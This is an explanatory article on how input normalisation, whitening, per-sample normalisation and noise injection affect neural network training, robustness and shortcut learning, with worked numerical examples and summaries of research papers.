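# How input normalisation and noise injection affect what neural networks learn and how robust they are

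## What are input normalisation and noise injection?

Input normalisation and noise injection are two common steps in training a neural network. Input normalisation is any fixed rule that shifts and rescales the inputs before they reach the network, so that an age in years and a blood count in the hundreds of thousands become numbers of similar size. Noise injection adds random values to the inputs during training, usually in the hope that the trained network will cope better with imperfect data. Each step takes only a line or two of code but can change what the network learns. The two also interact, because the scale of the inputs determines how large a given amount of noise is relative to them.

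### Networks, losses and representations

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, most of them weights, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs x by weights W, adds constants b, and applies a simple nonlinear function φ to the sums, giving the output h = φ(Wx + b). The last layer's output is the prediction, such as an image's class or tomorrow's electricity demand.

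The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the predictions are. For a forecast, it might be the average squared difference between predicted and true values. Gradient descent, the usual way of reducing the loss, calculates how it would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it: w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Training repeats this many thousands of times. In the first layer, ∂L/∂w is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies, so the scale of the inputs affects the speed of training.

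The values h in the inner layers form the network's representation of an input. Two photographs of the same cat may differ in nearly every pixel and still produce similar activations in a late layer. In the textbook chapter *Regularization for Deep Learning*, by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, one goal of learning from partly labelled data is to give examples of the same class similar representations, so that even a simple linear classifier can separate the classes.

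### Min-max scaling, standardisation and whitening

The vocabulary here is untidy. *Normalization, Standardization and Rescaling* (2016), a repost of an old FAQ on neural networks, gives two meanings for "normalizing" a vector: dividing it by its length, and (often, in writing on neural networks) rescaling it by its minimum and range so that all values lie between 0 and 1. The second of these is min-max scaling:

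x′ = (x − min) / (max − min)

Standardisation subtracts the mean m and divides by the standard deviation s:

x′ = (x − m) / s, where s² is the average of (x − m)²

Take four invented patients with two measurements each.

| Patient | Age (years) | Platelets (per µL) | Age, min-max | Platelets, min-max | Age, standardised | Platelets, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 320,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −1.67 | 1.40 |
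| B | 55 | 260,000 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| C | 55 | 180,000 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.33 | −1.40 |
| D | 65 | 240,000 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 | −0.20 |

The ages add up to 200, so their mean is 50. The deviations are −25, 5, 5 and 15, and their squares add up to 900. Dividing by four gives 225, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 15. Patient A's age therefore becomes −25/15 = −1.67. The same arithmetic on the platelet counts gives a mean of 250,000 and a standard deviation of 50,000. In the raw table the platelet column varies over three thousand times as much as the age column, but after standardisation both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The original table can be recovered exactly using the two means and two standard deviations.

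Min-max scaling is just as reversible, but it depends only on the smallest and largest values in each column. If a clerk typed D's age as 650, the other three patients' ages would all fall in the bottom 5% of the range.

Neither method touches the relation between the columns. In this table the older patients tend to have fewer platelets, and the correlation is −0.73 both before and after standardisation. Whitening removes that as well. Ioffe and Szegedy's 2015 paper *Batch Normalization* defines whitened inputs as linearly transformed to have zero means and unit variances, and decorrelated. In symbols:

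x′ = A(x − m), with A chosen so that A C Aᵀ = I

where C is the covariance matrix of the data (the table of variances and covariances) and I is the identity matrix. With two standardised columns the recipe is short. Take their sum and their difference, each divided by √2; these two new quantities are uncorrelated. For the four patients the variance of the sum is 1 − 0.73 = 0.27 and that of the difference, age minus platelets, is 1 + 0.73 = 1.73. Dividing each by its own standard deviation, 0.52 and 1.32, finishes the job, and patient A ends up at (−0.37, −1.65). The division nearly doubles the direction in which the patients hardly differed and shrinks the one in which they differed most. If that quiet direction held mostly measurement error, whitening has just turned the error up. The answer is also not unique, since any rotation of whitened data is still white.

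Ioffe and Szegedy's own method, batch normalisation, applies a similar rescaling to the activations between a network's layers. It differs from input normalisation, although both are often called "normalisation".

### Which statistics apply to a new input

The formulas do not specify which data the mean and standard deviation come from. Dataset-level normalisation computes them once, on the training data, and then freezes them, so new data do not change them. With these stored values, a new patient aged 80 with 150,000 platelets becomes (2, −2). Under min-max scaling with the stored range, the same patient's age becomes 1.375, which is outside the 0-to-1 interval that the training data occupied.

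Per-sample normalisation computes the statistics afresh from each input. It needs inputs made of many comparable numbers, such as the pixels of an image or a run of hourly readings; a mean of one patient's age and platelet count would be meaningless. Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, set the two schemes side by side for time-series forecasting, where a network receives a "look-back" window of past values and predicts the values that follow. Their standard scheme uses one mean and one standard deviation for all the training windows together. In the per-sample scheme, a window x of L values has its own:

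m_x = (1/L) Σ xᵢ and s_x² = (1/(L − 1)) Σ (xᵢ − m_x)²

Per-sample normalisation removes a window's level and scale. A window of 100, 110, 120 has mean 110 and standard deviation 10, so it becomes −1, 0, 1. A window of 1,000, 1,100, 1,200 becomes the same three values. The standard deviation here uses the divisor L − 1 instead of the window length L, which is a common statistical convention and hardly matters for long windows.

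The forecast still has to be in kilowatts, so reversible instance normalisation, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2022, undoes the scaling at the end. Without an optional learned adjustment, the forecast is ŷ = s_x · f(x′) + m_x. The network f predicts in relative terms, and the window's own statistics, s_x and m_x, restore the prediction's scale and level.

At test time, dataset-level normalisation uses statistics from the training data, while per-sample normalisation uses statistics from the current input. If electricity use has risen since training, the stored mean is out of date and the normalised inputs are not centred on zero. Berthelier and colleagues give this as the reason standard normalisation cannot handle such a distribution shift. Per-sample normalisation recentres every window automatically, but has the drawback just mentioned.

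### Forms of noise

Noise injection replaces a training pair (x, y) with (x′, y), changing the input but keeping the correct answer. *Regularization for Deep Learning* treats it as a form of data augmentation, which means making extra training examples by altering existing ones. This is justified because many classification tasks, and some regression tasks, should still be solvable after a small random change to the input. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Effects of Training with Noisy Inputs*, use "jitter" for noise added on purpose, to distinguish it from the uncontrolled noise already in the data.

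Four forms are common.

- Additive Gaussian noise: x′ = x + ε, with a separate ε for every number in the input, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
- Multiplicative noise: x′ = x · (1 + ε), so that large values receive large disturbances and a value of exactly zero receives none.
- A constant offset: x′ = x + c, with one random c for the whole input, as when a sensor drifts or a photograph comes out too bright.
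- Masking: x′ = r · x, where r is 0 or 1 at random, so that some values disappear.

The effect of injected noise depends on how and when the inputs are scaled. If the patient table is standardised first, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 corresponds to 1.5 years on age and 5,000 per µL on platelets. On the raw table, the same σ would blur ages by about five weeks and have practically no effect on the platelet counts. Masking a platelet count with zero describes a patient with no platelets if the column is raw, but an average patient if it is standardised. Per-sample normalisation applied after a constant offset cancels the offset completely.

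Gaussian noise is the default, but other distributions can be used. In *Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise*, Yuan, Li and Kuruoğlu (2023) trained networks with α-stable noise, a family that includes the Gaussian at α = 2 and produces larger and more frequent spikes as α falls. Below α = 2 the variance is infinite, so a dispersion parameter replaces σ as the measure of the noise's strength. They scaled their images to the range 0 to 1, added the noise, and then clipped every pixel back into that range. Clipping can make the noise that reaches a network quite different from the noise in the formula. With α below 0.5, it affected roughly a third of the pixels, which they considered too many for reliable results.

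Methods also differ in when they add noise. In their single-noise experiments, Yuan and colleagues made ten noisy copies of each dataset and trained on them together with the clean originals. The procedure that Reed and Marks describe adds new noise each time a training example is used, so the network never receives exactly the same input twice and cannot simply memorise it.

Noise can be added to outputs, hidden layers, weights and gradients as well as inputs, as Abdolazimi, Jin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Harnessing the Power of Noise*. They use "noise" broadly enough to include a constant, which is the best noise to add in some of the signal-detection problems they survey. The effect of noise depends on where it is added. An's 1996 paper *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* derives what training minimises in several of these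 cases. Input noise favours outputs that vary smoothly with the input, whereas weak noise on the outputs only adds a constant to the objective and so cannot help the network generalise. Dropout, which switches off hidden units at random during training, is also a form of noise injection. *Regularization for Deep Learning* describes it as building new inputs by multiplying by noise.

Adding noise at test time is separate from training with it. Researchers add noise to test inputs to measure how well a trained network performs on them. A deployed system can also add noise to each input, for instance by making many noisy copies and taking a vote among the predictions. A network trained with noise may run without it once deployed.

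### Corruptions and adversarial perturbations

Robustness is how well a network maintains its performance under a stated kind and size of input change. A corruption is a change not designed to fool the network, such as sensor noise, blur or fog. An adversarial perturbation is a small change chosen because it makes the network err. Yuan and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that random noise arises naturally when data are generated or collected, while an attacker usually runs an optimisation to find the smallest change that produces a wrong prediction.

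Random noise can change a network's output far less than an adversarial perturbation of the same length. Suppose a network's score is a weighted sum, w · x, of d inputs. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each input shifts the score by about σ‖w‖, because most of the disturbances cancel. The noise vector has a length of about σ√d. An attacker can align a perturbation of that length with w and shift the score by σ√d‖w‖, which is √d times as much. The small colour images of CIFAR10, a standard test set, have 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input values, so the factor is about 55. Real networks are not linear, so the exact figure will not carry over to them, but good results under random noise are still weak evidence of robustness to attacks.

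To measure robustness to corruptions, testers damage a test set in known ways and count how many of the network's answers remain correct. MNIST-C and CIFAR10-C are ready-made damaged versions of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, with damage including noise, blur and weather effects. Yuan and colleagues used both only for testing. The average score depends on which types of damage a collection includes, because a network can do well on noisy images and badly on foggy ones.

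To measure robustness to adversarial perturbations, the tester sets a size limit ε and a way of measuring size, such as the largest change to any pixel. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the limit. Nobody can try them all, so in practice an attack algorithm searches for one that causes a misclassification. A stronger attack might succeed where this one fails, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

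### Early history

Both practices are decades old. The usual reference for input scaling is *Efficient Backprop* (Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998), which collects practical tricks for training networks and explains why they work. Berthelier and colleagues still cite that chapter for the finding that training goes better when input features have similar distributions centred on zero.

*Regularization for Deep Learning* credits training with noise to a 1991 paper by Sietsma and Dow, but Yuan and colleagues trace experiments back to Plaut and colleagues in 1986 and Sietsma and Dow in 1988. In 1991, Koistinen and Holmström's *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training With Noise* connected the method to kernel regression, a statistical technique that predicts by averaging over nearby examples.

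Three questions remain. What does rescaling change about learning, given that it is often reversible? Which disturbances does a network handle better after training with noise? When does either step do harm, whether by removing information the task depends on or by failing once the system is in use?

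## If rescaling loses no information, why does it change what a network learns?

A network's first layer can do the same arithmetic as dataset-level standardisation. Take a unit that receives the standardised age and platelet count of the four patients above, with weights 0.6 and −0.9 and a constant of 0.2. A unit that receives the raw table gives exactly the same output if its weights are 0.6/15 = 0.04 and −0.9/50,000 = −0.000018 and its constant is 2.7. For patient A, both come to −2.06. The general conversion is:

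raw weight = w / s, and raw constant = b − Σ w · m / s

Torres-Moreno and Gordon (2018), in *Adaptive Learning with Binary Neurons*, applied this conversion after training, so that the finished classifier ran on data in the user's own units. The set of functions that the network can express is therefore the same with or without standardisation. (Per-sample normalisation is another matter, because no fixed weights can undo it.)

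In *Normalization Influence on ANN-Based Models Performance*, Niño-Adan, Portillo and colleagues (2021) trained small networks on four regression datasets. They scaled the inputs by their standard deviation, range or median absolute deviation, and used the same 50 sets of initial weights each time. The units had no nonlinearity, so every network computed a weighted sum of its inputs and could make the same predictions under all three scalings. The choice of scaling still affected performance. Training stopped after 300 iterations, or sooner if ten passed without improvement, so the difference probably arose because the networks took different paths and stopped in different places.

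Training on the raw patient table differs from training on the standardised one from the first step. Suppose the initial weights are random numbers of around 0.1. On the raw table, platelets then change a unit's sum by about 5,000 from one patient to the next, while age changes it by 1.5, so the untrained network's output depends almost entirely on platelets. On the standardised table, both columns start with equal influence.

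### Two inputs with different spreads

The effect on training is easiest to see with two inputs. Let a model predict y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the inputs are uncorrelated and have mean zero, x₁ has standard deviation 1 and x₂ has standard deviation 100. Take half the average squared error as the loss, and write e₁ and e₂ for the distances of the weights from their best values. Apart from a constant, the loss is

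L = ½ (1 · e₁² + 10,000 · e₂²)

The input variances, 1 and 10,000, are also the curvatures of the loss, meaning how fast its slope changes as each weight moves. A gradient descent step of size η multiplies each weight's distance e from its optimum by (1 − η × curvature).

If η exceeds 0.0002, the second weight overshoots by more at each step and training diverges. At η = 0.0001, the second weight reaches its best value in one step, but the first weight's error is multiplied by 0.9999 at each step, so cutting it to 1% of its initial value takes ln(0.01)/ln(0.9999), or about 46,000 steps. After standardisation both curvatures are 1, so a single step with η = 1 brings both weights to their best values.

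The condition number, κ, is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. *Preconditioning for Accelerated Gradient Descent Optimization and Regularization* (Ye, 2024) gives the standard result that, with the best possible step size, each step near a minimum multiplies the error by about (κ − 1)/(κ + 1). For κ = 10,000, reducing the error 100-fold still takes about 23,000 steps, so tuning the step size only halves the number of steps. The result applies to gradient descent on the full dataset, close to a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Most networks train on small random batches, and Ye describes extending the result to that case as an open problem.

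Something similar holds in the first layer of a real network. For one unit, the curvatures come from the product X S Xᵀ. Each row of X holds one input's values across the dataset, with an extra row of ones for the unit's constant, and S depends on the loss. Rows of very different lengths give a large condition number, and standardisation makes every row the same length. Ye cites a theorem by van der Sluis that when the rows have equal length, the condition number of X is at most √m times the smallest that any rescaling of its m rows could achieve. This factor is 1.7 for the patient table, which has three rows, and about 55 for CIFAR10 images. The guarantee is therefore much looser for the images, and strong correlations between neighbouring pixels can leave training slow even after standardisation.

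Slow training matters because training has to stop at some point. After 1,000 steps on the raw inputs, the first weight still has 90% of its initial error, while the second has none. Stopping there would give a model that depends almost entirely on x₂. With standardised inputs, the same number of steps gives a model that uses both inputs.

Even unlimited training does not always remove the difference. Practitioners often add a penalty on the squared weights to the loss, to discourage extreme solutions. Measuring age in centuries instead of years makes the required weight 100 times larger and its penalty 10,000 times larger, so the penalised model will use age less, however long it trains. Ye recommends applying the penalty to weights in the better-scaled coordinates, where equal penalties affect the inputs more evenly.

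### Off-centre inputs and saturated units

A non-zero mean also slows training. Take a single input with standard deviation 1 and mean 10, feeding a unit with one weight and one constant. Raising the weight raises nearly every prediction by about ten times as much, and so does a tenfold larger rise in the constant. Gradient descent can quickly find a combination that gets the average prediction right. It is very slow to trade one parameter against the other, which is what it must do to learn how the output depends on the input. The curvature matrix for the constant and the weight is

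[1, 10; 10, 101]

and its condition number is about 10,400, slightly worse than in the example with two inputs. Subtracting the mean brings it down to 1. Ye proves that centring never worsens the conditioning of the first layer's data matrix, and that the gain depends on how far the mean was from zero. Body temperature in degrees Celsius, with a mean near 37 and a spread of less than a degree, would be a bad case.

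If all the inputs are positive, a single training example either raises all of a unit's weights or lowers them all, because each weight's gradient is proportional to its input. Raising one weight while lowering another then requires zigzagging over several examples.

Large inputs can also make a unit less responsive. The function tanh, a common nonlinearity, levels off, or saturates, near −1 and 1. Its slope is 0.71 at an input of 0.6 but roughly one millionth at 7.5, and the gradient for every weight feeding the unit is multiplied by that slope. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) reports that the inputs to tanh lay between 7.5 and 10 in one control loop of a simulated baseline flight controller. Learning slowed, and the controller reacted violently to small tracking errors. A modified training method kept the values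 between −0.6 and 0.6. The large values in that case came from training rather than the units of measurement, but raw inputs in the hundreds can saturate a unit before training starts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Controller for 3D Path-following and Collision Avoidance* (2020), a study of an underwater vehicle, gives saturation as one reason for dividing each measurement by its largest value, such as 0.3 for sideways speed and π for roll.

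Other nonlinearities fail differently. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs max(0, x) and does not level off for large positive values. But with a weight of −0.5 on raw age and a constant near zero, its sum is negative for every patient. Its output and gradient are then zero for all of them, and it cannot recover unless something else in the network changes its inputs. On standardised ages, the same unit would respond to the younger patients. Radial basis function networks are even more sensitive to input scale. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) describes them as common in control. Each of their units responds as exp(−distance²/2σ²), where distance is measured from the input to the unit's centre and σ is the unit's width. An input ten widths from the centre produces a response of only about 10⁻²².

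### Do Adam and normalisation layers make scaling unnecessary?

Most of this theory concerns plain gradient descent, and few people now train large networks that way. Adam, a very widely used alternative, keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its square, and moves the weight by η · m/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. *Sliding Networks* (2026) writes out what happens when the gradients carry a scale factor d. If M and V are the averages without that factor, then

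m/(√v + ε) = dM/(d√V + ε) = M/(√V + ε/d)

The scale cancels except in the last term. With the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, that term matters only when gradients are extremely small. For example, at d = 10⁻⁹ and V near 1, the step is about eleven times too small.

Input scale still matters under Adam, which cancels its effect on the size of each step but not on the distance each weight has to move. In the earlier example, the inputs have standard deviations of 1 and 100. If both matter equally to the output, their best weights could be 1 and 0.01. Starting from zero with a learning rate of 0.001, Adam moves both weights by roughly 0.001 per step, so the second reaches its best value after about ten steps and the first after about a thousand. This hundredfold mismatch is smaller than the ten-thousandfold one under plain gradient descent. Even after the second weight reaches its best value, a stray step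 of 0.001 in that weight still changes a typical prediction by 0.1.

Ye is more optimistic about Adam, arguing that the average size of a weight's gradient tracks the size of the matching row of the curvature matrix. Dividing by that average, as Adam does, should therefore come close to the best rescaling. This works if the weights have errors of similar size, but in the example they do not, because an input with a large spread needs a small weight.

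Adam also rescales each weight separately, so it cannot remove the link that an off-centre input creates between a weight and the bias. For the input with mean 10, the best separate rescaling of these two parameters lowers the condition number from 10,400 to about 400, while centring the input lowers it to 1.

Ye shows that batch normalisation improves the conditioning of deeper layers as standardisation does for the first layer, under the simplifying assumption that batch statistics are constants when computing gradients. However, batch normalisation applied after the first layer's sums can't change the mix of raw inputs within each sum. On the raw patient table, a random unit's sum is nearly all platelets, and rescaling it to standard deviation 1 leaves age with a share of about 0.0003. A normalisation layer placed directly on the inputs would solve this, but that is equivalent to input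 standardisation with statistics from each batch.

Adam and normalisation layers make training far more tolerant of badly scaled inputs, but they do not make scaling redundant. Some newer methods depend on it. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (2026), which covers transferring settings such as the learning rate between networks, assumes inputs with unit variance and notes that other scales would require a different learning rate for the input layer. Torres-Moreno and Gordon standardised their inputs for a similar practical reason. With weights of fixed length as well, they could keep the same training settings for nearly all their problems.

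### Scale and the choice between features

If two features carry the same information about the answer, a network can use either, and the scale of the inputs helps determine which it uses. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how often it points to the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. A shortcut is a feature with high availability and lower predictivity, such as the background of a photograph when the task is to name the animal. A network that relies on a shortcut can do well on test data that resemble the training data but badly once the shortcut stops matching the label.

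They built artificial data in which they could set both properties. Each example has a label of −1 or +1 and two underlying numbers, a core feature z_c and a shortcut feature z_s. A random direction for each feature spreads it over 100 inputs:

x = α_s · u_s · z_s + α_c · u_c · z_c

Here u_s and u_c are random vectors of length 1, and the amplifications α_s and α_c control the features' scale. The core feature's sign matched the label 90% of the time. In the main comparison, the shortcut's sign matched the label 85% of the time, but its amplification was 64 times the core feature's. The networks trained on 3,200 examples.

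Because the two features are correlated, even a statistically optimal classifier uses the shortcut to some extent. Hermann and colleagues therefore tested each network on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features, measured how closely its answers followed the shortcut instead of the core feature, and subtracted the same measure for the optimal classifier. A score of zero means the network uses the shortcut exactly as much as the optimal classifier does. One of the networks they show scored 0.53, where the maximum is 1.

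When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied on the shortcut even though it was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased on the same data. Nonlinearity also increased the bias. With equal predictivity and 32-fold amplification, networks with ReLU or tanh units were more biased than linear networks of the same size. Linear networks were relatively unbiased throughout, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias.

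The linear result is consistent with the two-input example, where a linear model learned the larger input first, because that model depended too much on the larger input only while training was unfinished. Without a weight penalty, and with ample data, least squares has a single best linear prediction, and rescaling the inputs does not change it. A nonlinear network can fit the same training set in many ways, so scale is more likely to affect which fit it learns.

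Hermann and colleagues support this with a theorem about very wide networks with one hidden layer. In a linear network, sensitivity to the two features does not depend on their amplification. In a ReLU network, the more amplified of two equally predictive features always has more influence. If their predictivity differs, the more amplified feature has more influence whenever its amplification multiplied by μ exceeds the other feature's, where μ rises with predictivity and is 1.04 at 85% and 1.28 at 90%. A shortcut that is 85% predictive therefore needs only about 1.24 times the amplification of a 90% predictive feature to have more influence than it. The theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. It also relies on an approximate formula for the ReLU network and on data tightly clustered around two centres, unlike most real data.

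Standardising the inputs one by one would not remove this kind of bias. Each of the 100 inputs is a mixture of both features, and the shortcut's part is typically some 64 times larger. Dividing an input by its standard deviation scales both parts by the same factor, so the core feature still accounts for well under a thousandth of the variance in a typical input. Standardisation does equalise features that have a column each, like age and platelets, but not features spread over many inputs, as is normal in images and sound.

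In an image, the equivalent of amplifying a feature is making it cover more pixels. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, to classify images of a circle and a square whose colours carried the shortcut and the core feature. The network relied too heavily on the circle when it was larger, even when its colour was less predictive than the square's. They found the same pattern in Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds on matching or clashing backgrounds. As the background became more predictive of the label in training, accuracy on pictures with clashing backgrounds fell much further than it did for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour all raised accuracy on those pictures. Even if every pixel in such a dataset has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the background can still fill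 most of the frame.

### Shortcuts in the neural tangent kernel

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, connect shortcuts to the speed of learning. The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output for another. In the limit of a very wide network it stays fixed during training. With squared error, the network's mistakes on the training set then split into independent patterns, and the mistake along pattern i shrinks as

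e^(−η λᵢ t)

where t is training time and λᵢ is the pattern's eigenvalue. The mathematics is the same as for the two inputs, with eigenvalues in place of curvatures: patterns with large eigenvalues are quick to learn.

Lim and colleagues calculate the eigenvalues for a linear network and clustered data. A direction has a large eigenvalue if it points towards a cluster that contains many examples or lies far from the origin. In a biased dataset, such as one where 95% of water birds appear over water, the shortcut holds in the big clusters, so the network learns it early.

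It may also keep relying on it. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, the final weight on the direction of cluster k has size

π_k ‖μ_k‖ / (V + π_k ‖μ_k‖²)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the examples, ‖μ_k‖ is the distance of its centre from the origin, and V is the average variance within clusters. Take two clusters at distance 1, with 90% and 10% of the data. If V is 0.5, the weights are 0.64 and 0.17. If V is 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.91, and the imbalance has nearly gone. The lasting effect thus depends on scatter within the clusters. This may explain why Lim and colleagues find a bias in linear networks where Hermann and colleagues prove there is none. The earlier theorem assumes very little scatter, and it concerns the scale of the features, not the number of examples in each cluster.

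In this formula, a more distant cluster has a larger eigenvalue, so learning is faster, but once the distance is large, the final weight falls as the distance grows. Lim and colleagues list this as a limit on what the kernel can reveal about the trained network, and they restrict their analysis to clusters at comparable distances. Part of the fall occurs because a larger input needs a smaller weight to produce the same output. The cluster's effect on the output at its own centre is the weight multiplied by the distance, and this product always rises with distance.

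Lim and colleagues also tested less idealised networks. For a small ReLU network, they added a patch to the corner of MNIST digits as a shortcut. As the patch grew from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels, the shortcut became more closely aligned with the kernel's largest eigenvalues. In a pretrained ResNet-18, shortcut labels for Waterbirds and for CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, were better aligned than the true labels. The ResNet-18 result is weaker evidence than it appears, because they chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions on the test set, and labels chosen that way are likely to be easy for the network.

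### What whitening removes

Whitening would put the core feature and the 64-fold shortcut on the same scale, since it equalises all directions, even those spread over thousands of pixels. But Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, prove that it can also prevent a network from using information in the data.

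Their argument starts from the first layer. Let X be the data, with one column for each of n examples and one row for each of d inputs, and let Z = WX be the first layer's sums. The layer must be dense, meaning that every unit receives every input. Gradient descent changes the weights by

W ← W − η · (∂L/∂Z) · Xᵀ

Multiplying both sides by X shows what happens to the sums:

Z ← Z − η · (∂L/∂Z) · K, where K = XᵀX

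K is an n × n table of the dot products between every pair of examples, which measure how similar the examples are. The data affect the update only through K, and they affect the starting values only through K as well, provided that the random initial weights favour no direction. Everything after the first layer receives Z rather than the data. For a new example, its dot products with the training examples take the place of K. A network of this kind therefore learns only from the labels and the similarities between examples. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same order would leave these similarities unchanged, so the network would learn equally well from the scrambled images.

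K also squares the difference in amplification between a shortcut and a core feature. In the data of Hermann and colleagues, the shortcut's contribution to the dot product of two examples is multiplied by α_s² and the core feature's by α_c², so a 64-fold difference in amplification becomes a 4,096-fold difference in the similarities from which the network learns.

When there are at least as many inputs as examples, whitening turns K into the identity matrix. Each example then has length 1 and a dot product of zero with every other, so a photograph of a cat is no more similar to another photograph of a cat than to one of a lorry. If the whitening statistics come from the training and test images together, the network can predict the test labels no better than chance. In practice the statistics come from the training set alone, so a test image still has informative dot products with the training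 images, and the first layer can interpolate between them. But the deeper layers, which usually hold most of the weights, learn nothing from the training images beyond their labels.

With more examples than inputs, whitening removes only part of the information. Wadia and colleagues count how many numbers are enough to fix everything in a dataset that can influence the predictions. For raw data the count is nd − (d² − d)/2, and for whitened data it is at most (n − d)d. For CIFAR10 images, with d = 3,072, the formulas give:

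| Examples | Raw data (millions of numbers) | Whitened data (millions of numbers) | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 4.7 | 0 | 0% |
| 4,000 | 7.6 | 2.9 | 38% |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 21.3 | 82% |
| 50,000 | 148.9 | 144.2 | 97% |

The difference is always (d² + d)/2, or 4.7 million, the number of separate variances and covariances among the d inputs. Whitening removes only this information. The amount lost is fixed, so it becomes relatively small as the number of examples grows, and Wadia and colleagues expect minimal harm when examples vastly outnumber inputs.

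The count does not measure how useful the lost numbers were. A linear model trained on raw data learns directions with large variance first, just as x₂ came before x₁. If the high-variance directions hold the signal and the low-variance ones hold mostly noise, stopping early gives a model that has learned the signal and little of the noise. The slow learning of the first weight, which needed 46,000 steps, would then protect the model from fitting noise. Whitening makes the model learn all directions at the same rate, so no stopping time lets it learn the signal without the noise. With enough data, both models would reach the same solution if trained to the end, but practitioners usually stop when performance on held-out data is best.

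Wadia and colleagues drew subsets of many sizes from CIFAR10 and trained on three copies of each: raw, whitened with training statistics, and whitened with statistics from all the images. When there were fewer examples than inputs, linear models and three-layer dense networks performed at chance on the copies whitened with statistics from all the images, as the theorem predicts. They did better on the copies whitened with training statistics, but always worse than on raw data. For the dense networks, a 20% gap in performance remained at the largest size, where examples outnumbered inputs about ten to one. By the count above, about 95% of the numbers remain at that ratio, so the missing 5% must matter a great deal.

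Whitening did speed up training. On the larger subsets, dense networks needed about a hundredth as many passes through the data to reach a fixed training accuracy. Someone short of computing time might accept some loss of accuracy for that speed.

The theorem does not cover convolutional networks, because their first layer applies the same small filters across the whole image. Whitening still harmed the wide residual network that Wadia and colleagues tested, but performance began to recover at dataset sizes smaller than the number of inputs. The researchers suggest that knowledge of images built into the architecture can compensate for some of the loss.

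The theorem about lost information applies to whitening, not standardisation. Standardising leaves the correlations between inputs in place, so some directions still vary far more than others and K still shows which examples resemble each other. It changes those similarities by giving more weight to inputs that varied little, which can help or hurt. The two operations are the same only when the inputs are uncorrelated, as in the example with standard deviations of 1 and 100. With two inputs and thousands of examples, the loss is negligible.

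Wadia and colleagues tested a middle course between full whitening and none, using second-order optimisers. These divide the gradient by the curvature instead of changing the data, which for a linear model with squared error is equivalent to gradient descent on whitened inputs. Pure second-order optimisation trained faster than gradient descent but did worse on test data, even in a convolutional network. The researchers then blended the curvature matrix with the identity matrix, so that the optimiser equalised the directions of large curvature and treated the rest much as gradient descent does. On 10,240 CIFAR10 images, a roughly even blend needed fewer steps than gradient descent and reached a lower test loss.

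## When does a network see only relative values, and what does it lose?

Only per-sample normalisation makes a network learn relative values instead of absolute ones. Dataset-level normalisation shifts and scales every input in the same way, so inputs that differed in level still differ afterwards.

Three short windows show the difference. The middle column uses a stored mean of 50 and a stored standard deviation of 50.

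| Window | Dataset-level | Per-sample |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6 | −0.96, −0.92, −0.88 | −1, 0, 1 |
| 102, 104, 106 | 1.04, 1.08, 1.12 | −1, 0, 1 |
| 20, 40, 60 | −0.60, −0.20, 0.20 | −1, 0, 1 |

After dataset-level normalisation, the second window is still far above the first, and the third still rises ten times as fast as the other two, so a network can learn a different response to each. After per-sample normalisation the three inputs are identical, so the network must give the same output for all of them, regardless of its size or how long it trains.

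### What disappears and what stays

Per-sample standardisation gives the same result for a window x and for any window ax + b with a > 0. It preserves the direction of change, so the falling sequence 6, 4, 2 becomes 1, 0, −1. In a window of L values, it fixes the mean and standard deviation and leaves L − 2 numbers free. A week of hourly readings therefore loses 2 numbers out of 168. The level may be the most informative number in the window, so, as with whitening, the count does not measure how much useful information is lost.

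Other per-sample statistics remove different information. Subtracting the mean without dividing makes 2, 4, 6 and 102, 104, 106 identical but keeps 20, 40, 60 distinct. Dividing by the mean, which Berthelier and colleagues list as "relative" normalisation, turns both 2, 4, 6 and 20, 40, 60 into 0.5, 1, 1.5, while 102, 104, 106 becomes roughly 0.98, 1, 1.02. They also describe a compromise between dataset-level and per-sample scaling, which uses the mean and standard deviation of each customer's training history. This removes differences between customers but preserves a later rise in one customer's consumption. However, it requires a history for every new customer.

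When each time step has several measurements, it also matters whether they share a mean and standard deviation. The official code for reversible instance normalisation, *RevIN* (2022), calculates both separately for each feature in each sequence. If a site's electricity supply runs 100, 110, 120 and its demand runs 50, 55, 60, the two become identical after normalisation, and the network's input no longer shows that supply is twice demand. Sharing one mean and standard deviation would keep the supply values above the demand values but still lose the ratio between them. It also makes sense only for features in the same units.

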